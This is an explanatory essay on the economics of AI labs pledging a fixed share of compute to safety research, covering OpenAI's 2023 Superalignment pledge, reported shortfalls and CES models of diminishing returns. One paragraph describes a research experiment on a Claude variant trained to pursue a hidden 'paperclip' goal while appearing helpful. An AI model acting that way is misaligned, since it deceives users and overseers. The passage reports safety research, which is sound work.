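# Marginal returns when an AI lab pledges a fixed share of its compute to safety

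## What a compute pledge promises and what safety research needs

A compute pledge is a promise by an AI developer to reserve part of its computing power for research on making AI systems safe. In a fixed-share pledge, that part is a set percentage of the developer's compute. OpenAI made the best-known one in 2023, when it promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then. Some policy proposals would now make a minimum share compulsory. How much a pledge helps depends on how safety research turns computing power into results, and therefore on the people who do the research.

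"Compute" means computing power. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) defines it as the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. It can be measured in operations, the single steps of arithmetic that chips perform, or in chip-hours, where a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. Because chips differ in speed, analysts usually convert them into equivalents of a standard model, Nvidia's H100. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, up from 400,000 a year earlier and 100,000 the year before that. Epoch AI calls these figures more tentative than its usual data, but they show the scale. Running day and night, 1.7 million H100s supply about 15 billion chip-hours a year, so one percentage point of that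 stock supplies about 150 million chip-hours a year.

### Three uses for the same chips

A frontier lab, a company that builds the most capable models, can use its compute in three ways. Capability research trains stronger models and tests better methods of building them. Safety research tries to make those models less likely to cause harm. The rest goes to inference, which means running the models for customers to answer questions, write code and do other paid work. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, treats all three as drawing on a single stock, so compute used for safety research can't also serve customers or advance the frontier. This seems to match practice. As Gan notes, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", though it also warns investors that it could end up holding infrastructure poorly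 suited to its needs.

Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026, published ahead of its stock-market listing, gives unusual detail on how one lab divides its compute. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of a compute bill of $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. Free users accounted for at most another 7 percent, and training, research and internal use made up the remaining two thirds or so, which includes safety research. Anthropic estimates, in a figure Gan cites, that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety, but the estimate covers one week and relies on best-effort labels. If that week was typical of the half-year and spending was proportional to compute used, safety took roughly 4 percent of Anthropic's total compute, which is a useful comparison when a lab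 pledges 10 or 20 percent.

A lab can take extra compute for safety from its customers or from its capability research. Taking it from customers reduces their service, and Anthropic already reports more demand than it can meet. Taking it from capability research delays the next model. IFP, an American think tank, favours taking it from research once automated AI research passes a threshold of risk. It would use incentives to move resources out of that research and into serving users or making the research safer.

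### What safety research consumes

Much safety research needs large models, because worrying behaviours in a large model may never appear in a small one. In the agenda for its in-house institute on AI's effects on society, Anthropic (2026) repeated its long-held view that effective safety research requires close contact with frontier systems. Anthropic sells such systems and so has an interest in believing this, but it is hard to see how anyone could study the failings of the newest models without access to them.

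Safety research can require a large model without requiring much compute. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes an example from 2023. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, was working on a variant of Claude that would deceive its users, with a public goal of giving helpful answers and a private goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. The team wanted to know whether a standard training method, in which human judgments of a model's answers steer its later behaviour, would remove the deception. Work of this kind starts from an existing model and uses compute only for some further training and a large number of test questions, which is little compared with the compute needed to build the model.

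Researchers are harder to do without. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, warned Hubinger against assuming that his hypothesis was true. Hubinger agreed, and added that if no deception survived, the team might not have tried hard enough to produce it. Running the same experiment a thousand more times would not show whether the hypothesis was wrong or the team had not tried hard enough, so somebody would have to think of a better experiment.

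Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, can take far more compute. When a model reads a text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers that nobody can interpret directly. In one common method, researchers run the model over a very large body of text and record these numbers. They then train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to re-express each list as a sum of a few recurring patterns from a dictionary that may contain millions. A larger model takes more compute to run over the same text, produces longer lists, and generally needs a larger dictionary, so the compute required rises as models grow. Using this method on a model near the size of the largest current ones is a frontier experiment.

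This process leaves researchers with a dictionary of patterns but no definitions. They must work out what each pattern stands for, test the guess by strengthening or suppressing the pattern and watching how the model's answers change, and decide which patterns matter for safety. AI models can draft some of the definitions and may eventually do more of the work. But a team that doubles the size of its dictionary without hiring anyone also doubles the number of patterns it has yet to interpret.

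### How much one more unit adds

A bakery can illustrate what economists call marginal product and diminishing returns. Two bakers make 100 loaves a day with one oven, 180 with two and 200 with three. With a fourth they still make 200, because they cannot shape dough fast enough to fill it. The marginal product of an oven is the extra bread from adding it while the number of bakers stays the same: 80 loaves for the second, 20 for the third and none for the fourth. This decline is called diminishing returns. The average output per oven is a poor guide to what another oven would add, since it is still 50 loaves with four ovens even though the fourth adds none.

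Ovens and bakers are complements, so a shortage of one limits the use of the other. If the owner hires a third baker, the fourth oven starts to be useful. A kneading machine and a baker's arms are closer to substitutes, since one can readily replace the other. Most pairs of inputs fall somewhere in between, and a standard formula, the CES function, uses a single number to describe how easily one input can replace the other.

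The marginal product of compute is the extra safety research a lab gets from one more unit of compute, with staff and everything else unchanged. Gan's model of a lab assumes that these returns diminish. Half of all safety learning needs no dedicated compute, because the lab picks it up from activities such as studying models it has already released. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. Doubling that share from 5 to 10 percent therefore multiplies the compute-dependent half by about 1.41 and raises total learning by only a fifth. Gan assumed these relationships and did not measure them. The formula also doesn't include the number of researchers, so safety knowledge grows at the same rate whether the team has ten members or a thousand. The model can therefore illustrate diminishing returns, but it cannot show whether a shortage of people causes them.

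The counterpart of the fourth oven is idle compute, which is compute reserved for safety that a team leaves unused or uses for work that adds almost nothing. Chips running at full capacity can still be idle in this sense. For example, a team with more compute than ideas can repeat the same test on ten more versions of the model, and the usage logs will show heavy use.

### A chip-hour and a claim on one

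An hour of unused chip time can't be saved for later, and in many cases the lab has paid for it anyway. According to Reuters figures from September 2026, repeated in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on computing over a decade. About 80 percent of that was non-cancellable or payable regardless of usage.

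A claim on later chip-hours is different because its holder can keep it for as long as the agreement behind it lasts. Labs routinely hold such claims because they have to book much of their capacity years in advance, before they know how much customers will use, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the terms of one such agreement from SpaceX's prospectus. Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity in SpaceX's data centres through May 2029, but either company may end the agreement on 90 days' notice.

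The distinction matters inside a lab too. Suppose a safety team is entitled to 10 million chip-hours this quarter but has good uses for only 6 million. If unused hours expire at the end of the quarter, the team can either lose the other 4 million or use them on work of little value. If it can instead lend them to the people who serve customers and draw the same number later, the chips do useful work now, and the safety team gets its hours when it has hired more staff or planned an experiment that needs more compute. However, the team has to trust the lab to return the hours.

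### What the next unit of pledged compute adds

If a lab pledges a fixed share of its compute to safety, that share grows as fast as the lab's total compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, also nearly fourfold, though this measures dollars rather than chips. A safety team's headcount of human researchers and engineers is unlikely to grow at that rate for long, because the lab has to find and train new people, and training them takes up the existing staff's time.

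Suppose a lab's compute quadruples each year while its safety team grows by half. After three years, the same pledged percentage supplies 64 times as much compute to a team about 3.4 times as large, or about 19 times as much per researcher. How much safety research would the next unit of pledged compute then add?

For the bakery, the answer would be close to nothing, but for a lab it is less obvious. Frontier experiments need more compute as models grow, so the safety team may need part of the increase just to maintain its previous pace. Gan's baseline comes close to assuming that the team needs all of it for this, since safety learning there depends on the share of compute, not the amount. Compute may also take over some of the researchers' own work, which would make a shortage of people matter less.

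Even a good answer would not settle what a pledge is worth, because a pledge can fail in more than one way. Most simply, the lab may break it by never providing the chip-hours, providing them too late to matter, or counting as safety research work it would have done anyway to improve its products. A cloud provider can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, as Gan points out, but it is harder to tell safety research from capability research.

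A lab may also deliver all the compute it pledged and get little safety research from it, because the safety team is too small to use what it receives. An auditor who counted only chip-hours would miss this problem.

A lab may also keep its pledge, and its safety team may use the compute well, but both might have happened without the pledge. A pledge binds when it makes a lab do more than it otherwise would. Take a lab that spends 6 percent of its research compute on safety, and suppose this is 4 percent of all its compute, as the rough estimate for Anthropic suggests. A pledge of 5 percent of research compute would not bind this lab, while a pledge of 5 percent of all compute would require it to increase safety compute by a quarter. A pledge of 30 percent of all compute would bind, but it would give a team of unchanged size more than seven times the compute the lab had chosen to give it,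 and much of that could sit idle.

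## Working out how much compute was promised

Whether a pledge binds depends on how much compute it amounts to. To interpret a pledge, a reader needs to know four things besides the percentage: the base (the total the percentage applies to), the period over which the lab will provide the compute, the recipient (the team or teams that may use it), and the purpose (the kinds of work that count). OpenAI's July 2023 promise is a useful example to work through because people have read it differently on all four points.

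### What OpenAI wrote

OpenAI made the promise in *Introducing Superalignment*, an announcement dated 5 July 2023. The company was starting a team, led by its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and its head of alignment Jan Leike, to work on superintelligence alignment, the problem of making AI systems much smarter than humans do what humans intend. It hoped to solve the core technical part of this problem in four years. OpenAI states the commitment twice. It first dedicates "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort", and later dedicates the same 20 percent "over the next four years to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment".

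The base is compute "secured to date", so it excludes anything OpenAI secured after July 2023. "Secured" could cover only the chips OpenAI could already use, or it could also include capacity booked for later years. Either way, the base seems to be all of the company's compute, including what it needed to run ChatGPT, and not just the compute it used for research.

The period is four years, ending in July 2027. OpenAI gave no schedule within it.

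The two passages differ on who would receive the compute. Most readers of the first would take "this effort" to mean the new team. In the second, OpenAI calls the team its "chief basic research bet" but expects "many teams to contribute" to developing new methods and putting them to use.

The pledge had a narrower purpose than safety in general. OpenAI said the new team's work was in addition to its existing work on the safety of current models and on risks such as misuse, disinformation and bias. The team was to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on "vast amounts of compute". To do this, it planned to train models on tasks too hard for people to judge unaided, using other AI systems to help evaluate the answers. It would automate the search for bad behaviour and for problems inside the models, and would deliberately train some misaligned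 models to test whether its methods caught them.

This plan helps explain why OpenAI promised compute rather than, say, a number of staff. If the plan worked, compute would supply much of the research labour. The plan also suggests that the team would need far more compute in later years, once it had an automated researcher to run, than at the beginning.

Press reports in July 2023 differed on what the 20 percent was a share of. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment* described the promise as 20 percent of "today's secured computing power", which is close to the original. The South China Morning Post dropped "to date" and wrote of the compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", so a reader could easily think the promise included later purchases. Leike didn't specify which compute he meant when he tweeted that "20% of compute is not a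 small amount", as quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Someone who saw only the tweet would probably have thought OpenAI was promising a fifth of all its compute every year.

### From a percentage to an amount

A hypothetical lab uses 100 units of compute in year 1, and its compute triples every year, to 300, 900 and then 2,700 units. In year 1 it pledges 20 percent of the compute it has secured to date, over four years. How many units has it promised?

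The pledge can be read as a share of the lab's computing capacity. The lab then reserves a fifth of the chips it has in year 1 for safety throughout the four years, which supplies 20 units a year. The pledge can also be read as a share of a fixed quantity of compute. A fifth of the 100 units is 20 units in total, which the lab spreads over the four years at 5 units a year. A reader who overlooks the words "to date" will arrive at a third answer, 20 percent of whatever the lab uses each year.

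OpenAI's own staff seem not to have known how much compute was promised. Kahn (2024), in the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites a person familiar with the Superalignment team who said there were never clear metrics for calculating the 20 percent. According to this source, nobody told the team whether it meant 20 percent in each of the four years or 5 percent in each. The source said it could even have meant 1 or 2 percent in each of the first three years and the bulk in the fourth, but this was to illustrate how far the promise could be stretched, not to report what the team received.

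The table shows the compute promised under each reading for the example lab, assuming 1 percent in the early years of the back-loaded version. Percentages in brackets are shares of the lab's total compute that year.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the year-1 capacity, every year | 20 (20%) | 20 (6.7%) | 20 (2.2%) | 20 (0.7%) | 80 |
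| A fifth of the year-1 quantity, spread evenly | 5 (5%) | 5 (1.7%) | 5 (0.6%) | 5 (0.2%) | 20 |
| A fifth of the year-1 quantity, mostly in year 4 | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.3%) | 1 (0.1%) | 17 (0.6%) | 20 |
| A running fifth of each year's compute | 20 (20%) | 60 (20%) | 180 (20%) | 540 (20%) | 800 |

The lab uses 4,000 units over the four years. A pledge that sounds like a fifth of its compute could therefore mean a fifth of that total on the most generous reading, 2 percent if the lab sets aside 20 units a year, or half a percent if it sets aside 20 units in all. Someone checking the pledge in its first year could not tell a fifth of each year's compute from a fixed 20 units, because the two amounts are the same that year.

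The gap between the two readings comes entirely from growth in compute. If a lab's compute multiplies by *g* each year, a fixed 20 units make up 20/*g*^(*t*−1) percent of its compute in year *t*. With no growth (*g* = 1), the share stays at 20 percent and both readings come to 80 units. If compute quadruples each year, about the pace Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI, the share falls to 5 percent in year 2 and 0.3 percent in year 4. A running fifth would then total 1,700 units, about 21 times the fixed total.

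Growth also gives the lab a reason to deliver late. In the back-loaded version, the lab hands over 17 units in year 4, when they are 0.6 percent of its compute. In year 1 the same 17 units would have been 17 percent, and the lab would have had to take them from customers or from training its next model. Late delivery isn't always bad for safety, since a team trying to build an automated researcher may have its best uses for compute at the end. But one unit a year may not be enough to build the researcher in the first place.

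The amount can also depend on what "secured" means. Suppose that by the date of the pledge the lab has signed contracts for 100 units in year 1 and 300 units in each of the next three years. If compute under contract counts as secured, the base is 1,000 units and a fifth of it is 200, compared with 80 if only the chips in use count. A running fifth would still be far more than 200, because the lab will later buy much more compute than it has booked.

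OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023 came to roughly 20,000 H100 equivalents, if that compute was about equal to the 100,000 that Epoch AI estimates for the end of that year. By the end of 2025, 20,000 was 1.2 percent of OpenAI's estimated stock. A fifth of the stock at that point would have been 340,000.

### What the team received

Kahn published his article on 21 May 2024, less than eleven months after the announcement. Half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team's work told him that OpenAI had never given the team anything close to 20 percent of the compute the company had secured by July 2023. The team received its compute through OpenAI's regular budget, which the company reassesses every quarter.

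OpenAI's researchers could also ask for "flex" compute, extra capacity for new projects that came up between the quarterly meetings. The sources said that OpenAI's leadership routinely turned down the team's requests. They said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and that others, including the chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

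A promise over four years could go unmet when compute is budgeted quarterly. In any quarter, managers who need chips for a product can postpone the safety team's compute and still intend to deliver it later. Without a yearly minimum, the team could not prove that one quarter's allocation was too small.

The sources disagreed about when the problems started. Five said that access to compute got worse after OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and the company then took him back. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman and never returned to work. The sources thought he was the only person on the team with enough standing in the company to win arguments over compute. One source said the shortage had existed from the beginning. If the others are right about Sutskever, though, the amount of compute the team got depended less on the public promise than on who was there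 to argue for the team.

Only part of this account is on the record. Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that its research was becoming harder and harder to do. His posts, as Kahn quotes them, support the claim of a shortage but give no amounts. The evidence for the size of the shortfall and for the refused requests comes from the unnamed sources, who told Kahn that they feared losing their jobs or their equity. OpenAI's separation agreements at the time did threaten the equity of former staff who criticised the company. The sources agree on the main point, which carries some weight, but they were close to a team that had lost a struggle over resources and are not neutral witnesses. OpenAI has the usage records that could confirm or refute their claims.

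By these accounts, the team had too little compute. One source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas, although the team did publish a paper in December 2023 on experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. The episode is therefore an example of a lab breaking its pledge, and it is not evidence that compute sat idle. It also does not show what would have happened if OpenAI had delivered all the compute it promised. The team had about 25 members when it ended. If the pledge amounted to 20,000 H100 equivalents, as roughly estimated above, each member would have had 800, or about 7 million chip-hours a year. The refusals came when the team had far less than this, so they suggest that it could have used more compute, but not that it could have used this much.

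Within days of Sutskever's and Leike's departures, OpenAI told the remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the company said it had moved the researchers into its broader research arm to avoid keeping them isolated. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied publicly to Leike. In the passages Kahn quotes, they thanked him and called for rigorous testing and a "very tight feedback loop", but did not address his complaint about compute.

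Until the Superalignment team was disbanded, OpenAI could still have been on schedule under the evenly spread reading, with most of the compute yet to come. The sources' claim that the team got nothing close to 20 percent is compatible with its getting 5 percent in the first year. But a disbanded team can't receive compute in years 2 to 4. If the pledge was to that team, and the sources are right about the first ten months, OpenAI failed to keep it on every reading in the table. OpenAI could still keep the pledge only if other teams were entitled to the compute too.

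### Who the compute was for

OpenAI took that position when American lawmakers asked about the promise. In a letter dated 22 July, five members of the US Senate (2024) asked Altman whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment "to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". They cited the 2023 announcement, but their paraphrase left out "secured to date" and replaced superintelligence alignment with AI safety, a much wider field. They asked what steps OpenAI was taking if it did plan to honour the commitment, and requested the actual percentage only if it did not.

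Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reports that the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied on 31 July that OpenAI would keep the promise over multiple years. In the letter, OpenAI maintained that it had always intended the commitment for safety work across the organisation and not for a single team. It did not state how much compute it had provided so far. The next day Altman posted a version, which NDTV reproduced, that promised "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company" but gave no date for measuring the total. None of these statements addressed the refused requests.

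OpenAI can reasonably argue that the compute was not promised to a single team, since it wrote in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute. Its case that the compute could go to safety work other than superintelligence alignment is weaker, because it described those teams as contributing to that goal and listed its work on the safety of current models separately.

A pledge for the wider purpose may not change what a lab does. Suppose the example lab already spends 4 percent of its compute on safety work of all kinds, roughly what section 1's estimate for Anthropic implies, and continues to do so. As its compute triples each year, it spends 4, 12, 36 and 108 units, or 160 in total. If all of this counts, the lab spends twice the 80 units it pledged without changing its plans. It would fall short only if the pledge required 20 units in each year, and then only in the first two years.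 If only superintelligence alignment counts, and the lab had done none before, the same pledge requires it to move 80 units from other uses.

A more recent figure from OpenAI raises the same question about what counts. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports the company's estimate of how much extra compute its new safety monitoring uses. This 20 percent is unrelated to the 2023 pledge and has a different base. If the estimate means 20 extra units for every 100 units of monitored work, monitoring takes a sixth of the combined 120 units, or about 17 percent. A lab could reasonably count those 20 units as a safety effort under Altman's 2024 wording, but under the 2023 wording it could count them only if the monitoring also helped to solve superintelligence alignment.

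## Finding where extra compute stops helping a team of fixed size

Suppose a lab delivers all the compute it pledged and gives it to one safety team of fixed size. How soon further compute stops helping depends on how well compute can substitute for people. The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function expresses this as a number. According to *The Origins of the CES Production Function* (2020), Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow introduced the function in a 1961 paper on capital and labour.

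Whitfill and Wu (2025) apply the function to AI labs in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, with research compute and labour as inputs and better algorithms as the output. Using their model for safety research assumes that safety teams combine compute and labour in a broadly similar way, which seems reasonable for experimental work but less so for theory.

### The formula

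For a safety team, the function is

*S* = [*aC*^*r* + (1 − *a*)*H*^*r*]^(1/*r*)

Here *S* is the amount of safety research the team produces in a given period, *C* is its compute and *H* is its headcount. Safety research has no natural unit, so it is easiest to set all three to 1 at some starting point and read later values as multiples of that. The weight *a*, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to staff. If *a* = 0.5, a 1 percent increase in compute at the starting point raises *S* as much as a 1 percent increase in headcount.

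The number *r*, which can take any value up to 1, determines how readily one input replaces the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − *r*), so *r* = −1 gives 0.5 (complements), *r* = 0 gives 1, and *r* = 0.5 gives 2 (substitutes). If researchers' pay rises by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a lab that wants the same research at the lowest cost will raise its ratio of compute to staff by half a percent when the elasticity is 0.5 and by 2 percent when it is 2.

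With *a* = 0.5 and *r* = −1, the formula becomes 1/(0.5/*C* + 0.5/*H*). This can describe a team whose studies each have a computing stage and then a human stage, in which the staff interpret the results and plan the next study. At the start each stage takes half a month, so the team completes one study a month. Doubling the compute halves the computing stage, so a study takes three quarters of a month and the team completes 1.33 a month.

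The formula divides by zero at *r* = 0, but as *r* approaches 0 its output approaches *C*^*a* × *H*^(1−*a*), which economists call the Cobb-Douglas function. With *a* = 0.5, that is the square root of the product of compute and headcount.

### Deriving the marginal product

The marginal product of compute is the rate at which *S* rises with *C* while *H* stays the same. To find it, let *Z* be the sum inside the square brackets, so that *S* = *Z*^(1/*r*).

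1. Only the first term of *Z* contains *C*. When *C* increases slightly, *Z* changes at the rate *raC*^(*r*−1).
2. When *Z* changes slightly, *S* changes at the rate (1/*r*)*Z*^(1/*r*−1).
3. Multiplying the two rates gives the effect of *C* on *S*. The *r* and the 1/*r* cancel, leaving *aC*^(*r*−1) × *Z*^(1/*r*−1).
4. Since *Z* = *S*^*r*, the last factor equals *S*^(1−*r*). And *C*^(*r*−1) is the same as 1/*C*^(1−*r*).

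The marginal product of compute is therefore *a*(*S*/*C*)^(1−*r*).

The ratio *S*/*C* is the average research per unit of compute. It falls as a team of fixed size gets more compute, and for any *r* below 1 the marginal product falls with it. The marginal product falls more steeply when *r* is lower. With *r* = −1, for example, halving the average cuts the marginal product to a quarter.

Doubling both compute and headcount doubles *S*, so it leaves *S*/*C* and the marginal product unchanged. A team of 100 with ten times the compute of a team of ten therefore has the same marginal product as the smaller team. The marginal product depends on compute per researcher, so a pledge that sets only the amount of compute can't guarantee that the compute will be useful.

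### Where output stops rising

When *r* is below 0, *C*^*r* shrinks towards zero as compute grows. (With *r* = −1 it is simply 1/*C*.) The first term in the brackets fades away and leaves (1 − *a*)*H*^*r*, so output approaches

(1 − *a*)^(1/*r*) × *H*

and can't pass it, however much compute the lab adds. In the example of the two stages, unlimited compute would make the computing stage instantaneous, but the human stage would still take half a month, so the team could at most double its pace. Because the ceiling is proportional to *H*, a lab can raise it by hiring.

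Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates these ceilings for the opposite case, with fixed compute and unlimited researchers. The same numbers apply to a fixed team with unlimited compute when *a* = 0.5, because the formula then weights the two inputs equally. The ceiling is 2 times the starting output at *r* = −1, 4 times at −0.5, 32 times at −0.2 and 1,024 times at −0.1. There is no ceiling when *r* is 0 or higher.

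A ceiling can be too far away to matter. At *r* = −1, nine times the starting compute brings the team to 90 percent of its ceiling. At *r* = −0.2, where compute and researchers are mild complements, the team would need nearly 14,000 times its starting compute to get even halfway. Ten times the compute would give it 2.8 times the research, not far below the 3.2 times that the formula gives at *r* = 0. Someone judging a pledge therefore can't conclude much just from knowing that compute and researchers are complements.

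As *r* falls without limit, the formula approaches fixed proportions, where each researcher can use a set amount of compute and no more. Output then equals the smaller of *C* and *H*, and surplus compute adds nothing. At *r* = 1, the inputs are perfect substitutes and output is *aC* + (1 − *a*)*H*, so each unit of compute adds *a* no matter how much the team already has.

### A worked example

If a team has *H* = 1 and *a* = 0.5, and *C* = 1 corresponds to 5 percent of the lab's compute, then pledges of 10, 20 and 50 percent give the team 2, 4 and 10 units of compute. The table shows the team's output for each share, with the marginal product of compute in brackets.

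| | 5% (*C* = 1) | 10% (*C* = 2) | 20% (*C* = 4) | 50% (*C* = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed proportions | 1 (0) | 1 (0) | 1 (0) | 1 (0) |
| *r* = −1 | 1 (0.5) | 1.33 (0.22) | 1.6 (0.08) | 1.82 (0.017) |
| *r* = 0 | 1 (0.5) | 1.41 (0.35) | 2 (0.25) | 3.16 (0.16) |
| *r* = 0.5 | 1 (0.5) | 1.46 (0.43) | 2.25 (0.38) | 4.33 (0.33) |
| Perfect substitutes | 1 (0.5) | 1.5 (0.5) | 2.5 (0.5) | 5.5 (0.5) |

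With *r* = −1, raising the team's share of the lab's compute from 5 to 20 percent increases its output by 60 percent. Raising the share from 20 to 50 percent takes twice as much additional compute but increases output by less than 14 percent. One extra percentage point increases output by about 9 percent at a 5 percent share, 1 percent at a 20 percent share, and 0.2 percent at a 50 percent share.

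At a 50 percent share, the next unit of compute adds almost ten times as much research with *r* = 0 as with *r* = −1, and almost twenty times as much with *r* = 0.5 as with *r* = −1. So a pledge of half a lab's compute could be largely wasted or could more than quadruple the team's output, depending on *r*, which nobody knows well. Whitfill and Wu's estimates pointed to complements in some cases and substitutes in others, depending on how they measured compute.

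In the first column, every row except fixed proportions has the same output and the same marginal product. So a lab can't learn *r* from a team's current position alone, even if it knows exactly how useful the next chip would be. It would have to see what happens when compute per researcher changes a lot.

The starting point is also an assumption, since a real team with a 5 percent share may already have more compute than it can use, or much less. With *r* = −1, a team with 1 percent of the lab's compute (*C* = 0.2) would produce a third as much as one with 5 percent, and the marginal product of its compute would be 1.39. Failing to deliver the first few percent of a pledge would therefore reduce the team's output far more than failing to deliver the last few.

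### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats headcount as fixed and lets compute grow without taking up anyone's time. But large runs take up staff time, because someone has to prepare the data, watch for failures and restart jobs that crash. Suppose a team with *r* = −1 goes from 4 to 5 units of compute. If nothing else changes, its output rises from 1.60 to 1.67. But if managing the extra unit takes a tenth of the staff's time, *H* is effectively 0.9 and output falls to 1.53. In the basic formula, adding compute can't reduce output.

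Reserved compute may also attract new staff. If the fifth unit helps the lab enlarge the team by a tenth, output rises to 1.80, a gain about three times that from compute alone. OpenAI seems to have expected something like this in 2023. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, read out a passage of the Superalignment announcement in which OpenAI promised compute just before appealing for researchers and engineers. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, mentioned the 20 percent in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) and then said, "We are hiring a lot of people." OpenAI was therefore recruiting and promising compute at the same time, but this doesn't show how many people joined because of the compute.

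A team also can't always divide its research into small pieces. If a frontier experiment needs 3 units of compute, a team with 2 can't run two thirds of it. The third unit may be worth more than the first two together, and the fourth may be worth little until the team has enough for another experiment. Whitfill and Wu deal with part of this problem in an alternative version of their model, where they replace compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it can run. They divide research compute by the compute needed to train a frontier model, then multiply by a factor for how much researchers can learn from smaller runs. If a run a thousandth of the size is informative enough, the same compute is enough for a thousand times as many experiments. The count still rises smoothly, though, so it doesn't capture the jump when a team first has enough compute for a run that it can't shrink.

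Large experiments also need many chips at once. In *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) analysed six months of records from 155,410 chips at the Chinese company Alibaba, where the largest generative AI job used more than 2,000 high-end chips at once. They found that free chips often went unused because they were scattered across machines or lacked a fast enough connection to one another. A safety team that receives 2,000 spare chips in small groups across several data centres may be unable to run an experiment that needs 2,000 chips together, even though an auditor would count the same number of chip-hours as if the chips were in one place.

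Returns also fall because a sensible team does its most promising projects first, so later projects are worth less even if compute and staff grow together. In the CES function, by contrast, doubling both always doubles output. Whitfill and Wu relax this by raising the whole expression to a power of at most 1, to allow for researchers who duplicate work or get in each other's way. With a power of 0.5, doubling both inputs would multiply research output by only 1.41.

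Forethought's more basic objection is that economists usually estimate *r* from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, so using the same *r* for a tenfold or thousandfold change is a guess. Estimates of *r* also tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms gradually invent ways of working that suit the inputs they have. A safety team that suddenly got ten times its usual compute might waste most of it in the first quarter, then reorganise its work around larger automated searches and waste much less a year later.

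Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, doubt that anyone knows the right function for how humans, AI capabilities and experimental compute combine in AI research. They suggest directly measuring an elasticity, by which they mean the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 percent change in one input, with the others fixed. For a safety team, the useful elasticity would be that of its research output with respect to its compute. In the example with *r* = −1, this is 0.5 at a 5 percent share, 0.2 at 20 percent and 0.09 at 50 percent. A lab could in principle estimate it by giving a team 10 percent more compute for a few months and checking whether the team gets 5 percent more done or 1 percent. But differences that small would be hard to distinguish from the normal variation in research output, and counting papers would reward the team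 for splitting one result across several papers.

### Signs of idle and of scarce compute

Without a reliable measurement, an outsider has to look for signs that extra compute has stopped helping. The most obvious is low utilisation, the proportion of available compute that a team uses. Boston University (2026) reports that researchers on a research cluster reserved 49,437 chip-hours from July to September 2026 and used 26,601 of them, or 54 percent. If a safety team's utilisation stayed near that level quarter after quarter, it would be fair to ask whether the team needed all its compute.

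However, people measure utilisation in several ways, and the results aren't comparable. The University of Chicago's *Utilization* page reports that users of its cluster took up 77.7 percent of the available chip-hours, but notes that this counts all hours assigned to a job, even if the chips sat idle. For its own research clusters, the chip maker NVIDIA distinguishes between chips that no job occupies, chips that a job occupies but doesn't use, and chips that a job uses inefficiently. Records of assigned hours can reveal only the first kind.

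Uptime Institute's *GPU utilization is a confusing metric* (2025) reports that the average training server is in operation 80 percent of the time, and that well-optimised models then get 35 to 45 percent of the computing performance the chips can deliver. Multiplied together, these figures come to about a third of the chips' theoretical maximum. A safety team that reached that level would be doing as well as most, and it would be wrong to count the other two thirds as idle.

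Teams may also have good reasons to leave chips idle for a while. At Alibaba, departments reserved capacity for busy hours and equipment failures, which left many chips idle at night. Li and colleagues describe a system that lends these chips to less urgent jobs and takes them back when the owners need them. It raised the proportion of chips assigned to jobs from 68 to 93 percent. A safety team that has to test each new model within days of its completion may need a similar reserve. But if the team trusts the lab's lending system, lends out half its chips every week and never asks for them back, it probably has too many.

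High utilisation is harder to interpret, because the chips may be busy with needless reruns. Repeating an experiment with different random settings shows whether the first result was luck, so the first few repeats are usually worthwhile. But the uncertainty of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. Three more runs after the first halve the uncertainty, while three more after the tenth cut it by only 12 percent. If a team's logs contain dozens of repeats for questions that five would have settled, more compute would probably help the team little.

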